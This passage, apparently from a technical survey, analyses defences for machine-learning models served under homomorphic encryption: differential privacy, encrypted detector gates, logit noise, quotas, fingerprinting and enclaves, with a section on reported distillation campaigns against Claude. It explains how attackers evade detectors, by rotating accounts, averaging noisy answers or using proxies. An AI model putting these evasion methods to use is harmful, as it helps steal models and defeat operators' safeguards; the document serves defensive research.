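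The formula also bounds the success of every membership inference attack. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The left side is then the attack's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so at the same false positive rate the bound is far above 100% and places no limit on the share of members the attack can identify.

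DP-SGD is the usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error on a group of records. DP-SGD calculates each record's contribution to the adjustment separately, shrinks any contribution above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum. This limits how far an unusual record can move the weights, and the noise masks the record's effect.

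Differential privacy combines easily with encryption because the noise is added during training, before the first client connects. The inequality covers every set S of possible models, including the set that would lead an attacker to a particular conclusion. The guarantee therefore holds for anything an attacker computes from the model, including the answers to any number of encrypted queries, even if the client extracts the whole model. It also holds after the weights are rounded for encrypted inference. It may not hold after fine-tuning, which many designers use to recover accuracy after replacing ReLU with a polynomial. If the fine-tuning reuses the private data, it needs its own noise, and its ε adds to the total.

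Differentially private learning does not slow down encrypted queries in arrangement 1, because the owner trains on plaintext and the finished network has the same layers with different weights. The 2021 experimenters called such defences infeasible because they would add too much computation for current HE schemes. That objection would be fair if the training itself ran on encrypted data.

### The cost in accuracy

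The noise matters less when there are more records, because each record has a smaller share of the result. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, trained a logistic regression on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Its accuracy was 92.42% without differential privacy and 91.78% with ε = 7.992 and δ below one in a billion. Samuelson works for a company and was promoting a rival method, so he had no reason to make the loss of accuracy look small. But logistic regression is a very simple model, and this ε is too large to guarantee much privacy.

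Maciazek and Allison found that protecting small datasets reduced accuracy much more. They added noise until their white-box attack succeeded no more than 1.5% of the time, with coincidental matches again at 1%. With ten training images, accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell by more than 30 percentage points. With 40 images, it fell by slightly more than ten points.

Even with these losses, the defence did not provide a strong formal guarantee. For MNIST, it needed an ε of about 7.2 with ten images and 6.0 with 40, while for CIFAR-10 values of 15.5 and 41.8 were enough. Maciazek and Allison set δ to N^(−1.1), where N is the number of training images, so δ is 0.079 for ten images. At that δ, a procedure that published one randomly chosen training image with probability 0.79 would satisfy the definition of differential privacy even with ε = 0, because each image would appear with probability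 0.079. DP-SGD does not publish images like this, and it did stop this attack, but these values of ε and δ do not rule out a better one. Maciazek and Allison note that known guarantees assume a much stronger attacker than theirs, and that finding tight guarantees for a realistic attacker is an open problem. An owner with ten images has to rely on tests against known attacks, and also loses a large part of the model's accuracy.

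### What differential privacy leaves exposed

Differential privacy protects the details specific to one record, but a model is useful because of the patterns many records share. If a hospital trains a classifier on 100,000 scans, removing one scan should hardly change its answers, with or without differential privacy. A client can therefore copy the classifier by the methods described earlier, and the copy will work about as well as the original. Differential privacy still protects the patients, because the copy is only another computation on the hospital's model, but the hospital no longer has exclusive use of its product.

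The same reasoning applies to property inference, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for an attempt to learn facts about the training set as a whole. A competitor might use it to estimate what proportion of a hospital's patients have diabetes. A procedure that hides each patient's contribution can still reveal that proportion accurately.

Protecting each record does not always protect each person. If a patient has five scans in the training set and ε is 1 for each scan, the differential privacy guarantee for all five together has an ε of 5, and the factor e^ε rises from about 2.7 to 148. This matters for model inversion in face recognition, where a whole class may consist of one person's photographs, and the model has to learn what they have in common to recognise that person. To protect each person, the model's owner has to define neighbouring training sets as those that differ in all of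 one person's records, which requires more noise.

### Reverse homomorphic encryption

For small training sets, Maciazek and Allison propose encrypting the model instead of the input. Their scheme encrypts only the new weights and leaves the input and the frozen network readable. The machine that runs the classifier produces an encrypted answer that only a trusted party with the secret key can read. This is arrangement 2, described earlier, with most of the network unencrypted.

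The integer scheme with the key 1001 shows the idea. The owner encrypts the weight 2 as 12 + 6 × 1001 = 6018 and the weight 3 as 23 + 7 × 1001 = 7030, and gives both ciphertexts to the machine. The frozen network turns an input into the features 3 and 1, which the machine can read. It computes

3 × 6018 + 1 × 7030 = 25,084

and sends the result to the key holder, who divides by 1001, finds the remainder 59 and reads 9. That is the correct score, 3 × 2 + 1 × 3. (The ciphertext leaks described in the section on security definitions apply here too, so a practical system would need the same precautions.)

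The arrangement avoids most of the slowdown of encrypted inference. The frozen layers run at normal speed, and a single new layer only multiplies ciphertexts by unencrypted numbers. Slow multiplications between ciphertexts, which are Zama's objection to encrypted weights, are needed here only from the second encrypted layer onwards. The face classifier in Maciazek and Allison's experiments has two new layers, but the first has just four neurons and the second has one, so the extra computation would be small.

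Someone who steals the machine gets only encrypted weights, which stops the white-box attack. The thief can run the classifier on any number of inputs but can't read the answers, so black-box reconstruction, membership inference and model extraction all fail. The owner adds no noise during training, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. This is the exception to the reduction noted in the section on query attacks.

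Acting on an answer can reveal it, as with the bank's fraud score. Suppose a shop uses a camera to detect banned customers, and the security office locks the door at each match. Anyone can then hold pictures up to the camera and watch the door to get a hard label for each one. The scheme also doesn't protect the privacy of the people in front of the camera, because the machine processes their images unencrypted.

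A commercial prediction service cannot use reverse encryption to keep its training data from its customers, because they are paying to read the answers. To protect the data, the owner has to train with differential privacy or give less informative answers. An owner with very few records may have to choose between a much less accurate model and not offering the service to outsiders.

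## Defending a model whose queries the operator cannot read

An operator who opens a prediction service to outsiders would normally monitor their queries. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list monitoring queries, perturbing answers and limiting access as three defences against copying. Homomorphic encryption prevents most monitoring because the operator can't read the queries. The operator can still perturb answers, limit access, strengthen the model before launch and look for stolen copies afterwards.

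### Detectors and encrypted comparisons

Attackers often send unusual sequences of queries. A search for an adversarial example produces a long run of nearly identical images, and many methods of copying a model use artificial images. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures how far each new query lies from the client's earlier queries that received the same label. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do. Stateful detection, from 2020, stores recent queries and flags any new query that is too close to them.

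A server can still compare encrypted queries, but it cannot read the result. In the integer scheme with the key 1001, suppose a client encrypts the digit 7 as 17 + 4 × 1001 = 4021 and then the digit 8 as 28 + 9 × 1001 = 9037. The server subtracts the first ciphertext from the second and gets 5016. Anyone with the key can divide this by 1001 and get the remainder 11, whose last digit, 1, is the difference between the queries. Without the key, the server cannot tell whether 5016 stands for a difference of 1 or 5. Since only the client holds the key, a check for suspicious queries produces a result that only the suspected attacker can read.

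Chaturvedi and colleagues review six detectors and reject all of them on this ground. One of the six compares each query with a cleaned-up version of itself. Another runs two models, one trained on ordinary images and one on transformed images, and flags any input on which they disagree. In both cases the result comes out encrypted under the client's key. (They describe the method in the PRADA paper as a network that compares hidden features. PRADA works differently, but the objection applies to it too.)

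They also object to a detector that learns how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next. They argue that it would need training on encrypted values, which current frameworks do not support. This objection is less convincing, because the owner can train the detector on its own unencrypted data before launch, and only the finished detector has to run on ciphertexts.

### What exposed large-scale copying

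Recent reports from AI companies about distillation illustrate what an operator loses when it cannot read queries. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Claude does not run under homomorphic encryption, so Anthropic could examine the prompts. The report describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, and prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

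The operator of an encrypted service would have missed both patterns. But Anthropic also used evidence that encryption does not hide. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. IP addresses and request metadata helped link the campaigns to particular companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and an operator can see which model a customer calls even when the query is encrypted. These are one company's findings about its competitors, but fraud detection commonly uses the same kinds of evidence.

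Encryption gives the operator one extra way to link accounts, because each client must upload evaluation keys and two accounts that upload the same keys belong together. An attacker can avoid this by generating new keys for each account, but at Kun's figure of 40 GiB per account for large models, 24,000 accounts would have to upload about a petabyte in total. Smaller models need much smaller keys, so the obstacle is minor for them.

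Three US agencies recommend some checks that would also work on encrypted traffic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. It also warns that distillers go through resellers whose systems automatically obscure information about the user. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a US House committee in which OpenAI made a similar complaint about "third-party routers".

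Resellers make traffic data much less useful. One proxy network that Anthropic describes ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed queries meant to copy the model with unrelated customers' requests. An operator who can read the prompts has some chance of separating the two, but one who sees only ciphertexts has to block the whole network or let the copying continue.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that, on early evidence, new measures had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The measures include account bans, usage caps, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company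 puts false positives at less than 0.1%.

An encrypted service could cap usage in the same way. It would also charge for blocked queries automatically, because it could not tell them from other queries. The classifier is the difficult part, because it would have to run under encryption and the operator could not read its verdict.

### Withholding answers under encryption

A server can act on a detector's output without being able to read it. Let f(x) be the model's answer and g(x) the detector's output, which is 0 for suspicious inputs and 1 for all others. The server computes both under encryption and returns the product g(x)·f(x), which the client decrypts to the model's answer, or to zeros if the input was suspicious. Chaturvedi and colleagues do not consider this possibility when they reject detectors whose output the server cannot observe.

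Suppose a service accepts whole numbers from 0 to 5 and returns f(x) = x + 4. All numbers wrap around at 11. The client has already queried 2, and the server wants to withhold answers to queries within 1 of it. It computes the difference d = x − 2 and then

g = ((d − 1) × d × (d + 1))¹⁰

If d is −1, 0 or 1, one of the three factors is zero, so g is 0. Otherwise the product is not a multiple of 11, and by Fermat's little theorem its tenth power leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11.

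- For the query 3, the difference is 1 and the product is 0 × 1 × 2 = 0. The client receives 0 × 7 = 0.
- For the query 5, the difference is 3 and the product is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which wraps around to 2. Since 2¹⁰ = 1024 leaves the remainder 1, the client receives 1 × 9 = 9.

The server does the same calculation whether it answers a query or refuses it, and never learns which queries it refused. This gate would interfere with any attack that relies on many similar queries, such as a search for an adversarial example. It would do less against someone who copies a model by querying it with varied, natural images.

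The gate takes a lot of computation. Even this tiny example needs seven multiplications in a row, counting the final one by f(x). For a 28-by-28-pixel digit with 16 brightness levels, the squared distance between two images can reach 784 × 15² = 176,400. Testing exactly whether this distance is below a threshold can require a polynomial of about that degree, which means about 18 multiplications in a row. A small digit classifier with two squaring layers needs only two. Stateful detection reduces the computation by comparing short summaries of the images, but the server must then also run, under encryption, the network that produces those summaries.

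The number of comparisons also grows quickly. If the server checks each query against all earlier ones, 5,000 queries require about 12.5 million comparisons. The server could pack many comparisons into one ciphertext. It could also keep only the latest hundred queries, but an attacker could then spread similar queries further apart in the sequence.

Some checks need much less computation because they do not involve past queries. If valid pixels have whole-number values from 0 to 15, the product x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 15) is zero for every valid pixel. The server can multiply this product by a fresh random number for each pixel and add the results to the answer. Valid images then get the correct answer, while an image with one pixel at 50 gets a random one. The product takes only four rounds of multiplication. This check would stop the out-of-range pixel attack described in the section on adversarial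 examples, but not an attack that keeps every pixel within the valid range.

False alarms are harder to deal with than on an unencrypted service. A radiologist who sends neighbouring slices of one scan produces a run of nearly identical images, just as an attacker would. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of inputs, a hospital that sent 10,000 scans a month would lose about ten answers. The operator would not know, and could not investigate a complaint unless the hospital handed over the scan. An attacker, however, can see every zero and learn to avoid the detector.

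The server cannot ban the attacker either, because it cannot read which queries were flagged. It can keep an encrypted count of flagged queries and withhold all later answers once the count passes a limit. This requires another comparison under encryption, and a client can reset the count by creating a new key.

The most serious limit is that the server cannot compare queries from different accounts. Each account has its own key, and subtracting two ciphertexts gives a meaningful result only if they are under the same key. An attacker with 100 accounts can therefore rotate through them query by query during a search, so that the server can never compare neighbouring queries. Special schemes can combine ciphertexts under several keys, but all the key holders must then help decrypt the result, and no honest customer would want to depend on a stranger to read a diagnosis.

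### Proofs about the input

A zero-knowledge proof lets the client show the server that its encrypted input meets some condition without revealing anything else about the input. Unlike an encrypted gate, a proof gives the server a result it can read, so the server can refuse invalid queries before spending several minutes computing on each one, and can suspend accounts that keep sending them.

A client could prove that every pixel lies in the normal range, or that it encrypted the image with no more noise than the rules allow. The second proof would keep noise flooding effective against a malicious client. A client could also prove that its new query differs enough from its earlier ones, although the proof would get longer with each query and would not cover the client's other accounts.

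Such proofs can only check conditions that someone can state exactly. A handwritten 7 with slightly brighter pixels and a photograph with an adversarial pattern are both valid images. A stricter rule would accept only pictures from approved cameras, which sign each image with a built-in key. The client would then prove that the encrypted image has a valid signature. An attacker could still photograph a screen, but would need a new photograph for every query and could not control the pixels exactly. The rule would also exclude honest customers with older equipment, and every client would need time and power to compute the proofs.

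### Noise on the scores

Xue and colleagues propose a defence that does not depend on the input. The server adds a little random noise to the encrypted logits before returning them, which takes one extra addition per reply. The noise is meant to be too small to change the winning class but large enough to mislead someone searching for an adversarial example, for instance with the team's own PI-Attack.

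Let A be the true change in the correct class's score between two of the attacker's queries. The server adds σΔ₁ to the first answer and σΔ₂ to the second, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. The attacker sees the change

D = A + σ(Δ₂ − Δ₁)

The attacker makes the wrong decision when D and A have opposite signs. The probability of this is

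S = ½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ)

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With σ = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the noise reverses a true change of 0.02 about 44% of the time and a change of 0.1 about 24% of the time.

The same formula gives the chance that noise swaps the two highest-scoring classes if A is replaced by the difference between their scores. For a difference of 0.5, the chance is about 0.02%. Xue and colleagues report a larger difference for most images in CIFAR-10. The defence works because each step of the attack changes the scores by much less than the usual difference between classes.

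The defence also trains the network with random noise of varying strength to make it more tolerant of noise. The table compares this defence with others on CIFAR-10. Attackers had about 200 queries per image for untargeted attacks and about 300 for targeted ones.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Untargeted attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.9% | 2.0% | 39.2% |
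| Noise on the input and in training | 73.7% | 10.4% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training | 67.9% | 49.1% | 86.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 74.1% | 56.2% | 88.0% |
| Noise on the logits and in training | 74.6% | 63.4% | 91.9% |

The best version still let more than a third of untargeted attacks through. An untargeted attack is enough for a malware author who only wants to avoid the label "malicious", though not for the user in the face-login example who wants to pass as the administrator. Xue and colleagues also claim that an attack needs more than ten times as many queries when the defence is used. The average query counts do not show this, because they are again close to the limit for every defence.

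An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. With n repeats, the chance of a wrong decision becomes ½ − ½ erf(|A|√n / 2σ). For a true change of 0.1, that chance falls from 24% to 8% with four repeats and 0.2% with sixteen. A search of 200 steps with sixteen repeats each would take about 3,200 queries, or 17 minutes at DuetFHE's speed of 0.326 seconds per image.

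When Xue and colleagues tested averaging over repeated queries, the defence's success rate fell to 83.5% against targeted attacks with three repeats and to 54.8% against untargeted attacks with four. With five repeats, the rates appeared to recover, to 92.0% and 61.9%, because the total number of queries was kept the same and an attacker who repeated everything five times could try only 60 changes instead of 300. These figures show how well the defence works alongside a strict quota, but they are little guide to how it would perform against an attacker with thousands of queries.

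Encryption makes averaging harder to prevent. An unencrypted service could recognise a repeated image and return the same noisy answer each time, which would make repetition pointless. An encrypted service receives a different ciphertext every time, even if the image is the same. To give repeated images the same noise, the server would have to calculate the noise from the encrypted image, which would take considerable computation. Even then, the attacker could get new noise by changing one unimportant pixel.

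### An offset that cancels

Xue and colleagues suggest two defenses against averaging, one of which is to use noise with a mean of 3 instead of 0. In their test, this raised the share of targeted attacks stopped from 83.5% to 90.7%, and of untargeted attacks from 54.8% to 64.2%.

Giving the noise a nonzero mean does not seem to stop an attacker from averaging it out, because the attacker uses the difference between two scores. If the true class scores 2.00 before a change to the input and 1.90 after it, an offset of 3 turns these into 5.00 and 4.90, and the difference is still −0.10. Xue and colleagues include a mean μ in the general form of their formula, but the formula concerns the difference between two noises, which has a mean of 0 if both noises have a mean of 3.

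Accuracy stayed at 74.5%, which suggests that the offset was the same for every class. If so, subtracting one class's score from another's would cancel it, even within a single answer. Converting the scores to probabilities also removes it, since softmax gives the same result when all the scores rise by the same amount.

The measured improvement needs another explanation. For each kind of attack, Xue and colleagues had chosen the number of repeats at which their defence did worst, so some improvement in a second test is likely by chance. But the gains across both datasets range from 6 to 15 percentage points, which may be too large for chance alone. The attack program may also have mishandled the offset, for example by comparing an answer with an earlier score that did not include it. A real attacker could correct that error with one line of code.

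Their other remedy is to add the noise one layer earlier. This stopped 85.8% of targeted and 59.9% of untargeted attacks, but the model's accuracy fell to 70.8%. If only a weighted sum follows the noise, the noise in the scores still has a mean of 0, and averaging removes it. If a squaring activation follows, a hidden value h becomes (h + σΔ)², whose average is h² + σ², and the extra σ² is again a constant that cancels.

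Noise in the model's answers is more effective against attacks that locate where neurons switch on or off, because averaging is too slow to restore the precision those attacks need. The noise hardly affects an attacker who trains a copy on the model's labels.

### May a semi-honest server add noise?

Chaturvedi and colleagues would reject this defence. They argue that encrypted inference assumes a semi-honest server, which may not tamper with the output, and that a malicious server allowed to alter outputs could mount a key-recovery attack. They also note that some methods perturb only the low probabilities, which the server cannot identify when the outputs are encrypted.

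The last point does not affect Xue and colleagues' method, which adds noise to every score. Whether a server that adds noise is still semi-honest depends on the protocol the parties agreed to. The protocol can define the answer as the model's logits plus noise with σ = 0.1. The ideal functionality then adds the noise, and a server that does the same is following the protocol. Specifying noise in the protocol gives a malicious server no new power, because it could send harmful ciphertexts either way.

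Adding noise to the answers makes the server harder to check. A client that sends several copies of a query and expects identical answers, as in Dong and colleagues' mix-and-check method, can no longer compare the scores exactly. A proof of correct computation would also have to show that the server drew the noise fairly. To counter distillers, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering the answers sent to suspected accounts. Singling out those accounts conflicts more clearly with a promise to treat all clients alike, and the agencies report that distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

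### Adversarial training

A model's owner can still use adversarial training when clients' queries are encrypted, because it can make altered images from its own training data before the service opens. The 2022 version of Xue and colleagues' paper lists adversarial training among the defences that encryption rules out, because the owner cannot see the clients' inputs, but the 2026 version tests training on images the owner makes itself.

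In that test, adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data. The resulting CIFAR-10 network stopped 86.2% of targeted attacks and 49.1% of untargeted ones. Its accuracy was 67.9%, almost seven percentage points below that of the network with noisy logits. On the retina photographs, training with adversarial examples gave 61.4% accuracy, against 68.1% for logit noise with noisy training.

These figures understate the advantages of adversarial training. It changes the model itself, so an attacker cannot average it away. It may also help against an adversarial image prepared on a copy and sent only once, whereas a little noise on the scores would rarely change such an image's label. It works with hard labels too. A stronger form might stop more attacks, though usually with a further loss of accuracy. The defence mainly requires additional training, and encrypted queries take no longer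 than before. Adversarial training did not prevent copying in Chaturvedi and colleagues' experiment.

### Labels, quotas and prices

Returning only the predicted class removes the scores that PI-Attack uses and makes exact copying and membership inference harder. But the attack on Concrete-ML still trained an approximate copy of the model using only class labels.

To return only the winning class, the server has to find it under encryption. For ten classes this takes nine comparisons, which the server can arrange in four rounds, like a knockout tournament. Customers also lose the model's confidence scores, so a doctor would no longer know whether the model was almost certain about a scan or nearly undecided.

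Query limits work just as well with encryption as without it, because the operator can count queries without reading them. It must count inputs rather than ciphertexts, however, because in some systems one ciphertext can carry hundreds of images. The table shows how a quota of 1,000 queries a day and a price of one cent per query would affect attacks from the earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account | Time with 100 accounts | Price |
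|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference for one record | 1 | Less than a day | Less than a day | $0.01 |
| Adversarial example, using scores | 200 | Less than a day | Less than a day | $2 |
| Approximate copy of a digit classifier | 10,000 | 10 days | Less than a day | $100 |
| Copy of a small neural network | 108,200 | 108 days | 1.1 days | $1,082 |
| Exact recovery of about 100,000 weights | 2.97 million | 8 years | 30 days | $29,700 |

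A quota helps against exact copying but does almost nothing to stop the attacks that need the fewest queries. Lowering it to 100 queries a day would delay the adversarial example only until the next day, and a busy hospital could no longer use the service. Raising prices would also hurt honest customers. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that a thief can recover the cost by selling access to the copy. That is true if the copy is good enough to sell and the owner does not find out.

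Quotas also depend on stopping people from opening many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported spread 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, so even a lifetime limit of 1,000 queries would not have stopped the average account. Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which people had often set up fraudulently. Such checks cost money and discourage some genuine customers. They also require clients to identify themselves to a service whose main attraction is privacy, although the encryption protects their queries and not their names.

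### Recognising a stolen copy

If an attacker copies the model, the owner can still try to prove it. Fingerprinting uses inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where independently trained models tend to disagree. The methods that Chaturvedi and colleagues review differ mainly in how they find these inputs. One method starts with an ordinary image and a heavily altered version that the model labels differently. It then repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary. Another makes one universal perturbation and adds it to a varied selection of training images.

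The owner records its own model's label for each fingerprint input, then sends the same inputs to the suspected copy. Suppose unrelated models match the owner's labels on an average of 30 out of 100 inputs, and the suspect matches on 85. If the inputs behave independently, chance would explain a result between about 20 and 40, so 85 would be strong evidence of copying. The owner should also test models trained on the same public data, because these resemble the original more than other unrelated models do.

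Encryption helps an owner who uses fingerprint inputs to test whether a service is running a stolen copy of the model. A thief who runs an unencrypted service might recognise these inputs and refuse to answer. If the thief offers the copy as an encrypted service, the owner becomes the client, and the thief cannot read the inputs. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out this reversal and consider fingerprinting the approach that still works. They are less hopeful about watermarks, which are marks an owner deliberately trains into a model, because thieves can remove them easily.

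A fingerprint may not carry over to an imperfect copy, however. The copies of the Concrete-ML model differed from the original in architecture and accuracy, so their boundaries could have been quite different. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not try fingerprinting them. The owner also has to find the copy and query it, which is impossible if the thief uses it privately. Fingerprinting requires few resources and does not slow down honest customers, but it cannot prevent adversarial examples or attacks on training data.

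### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operator cannot inspect. The processor signs a statement of which program is running, and the client checks it before sending a query that only the enclave can decrypt. The query is readable inside the enclave, so PRADA or stateful detection works normally and can compare queries from different accounts. The enclave can then flag an account for the operator to suspend without revealing the images that account sent. The model runs at nearly its usual speed, with the ordinary activation functions. But the client has to trust the manufacturer and the detection program, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels. Homomorphic encryption keeps the query secret even if the operator has complete control of the machine. An operator that needs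 to detect attacks across many accounts may still prefer an enclave if its customers accept the weaker protection.
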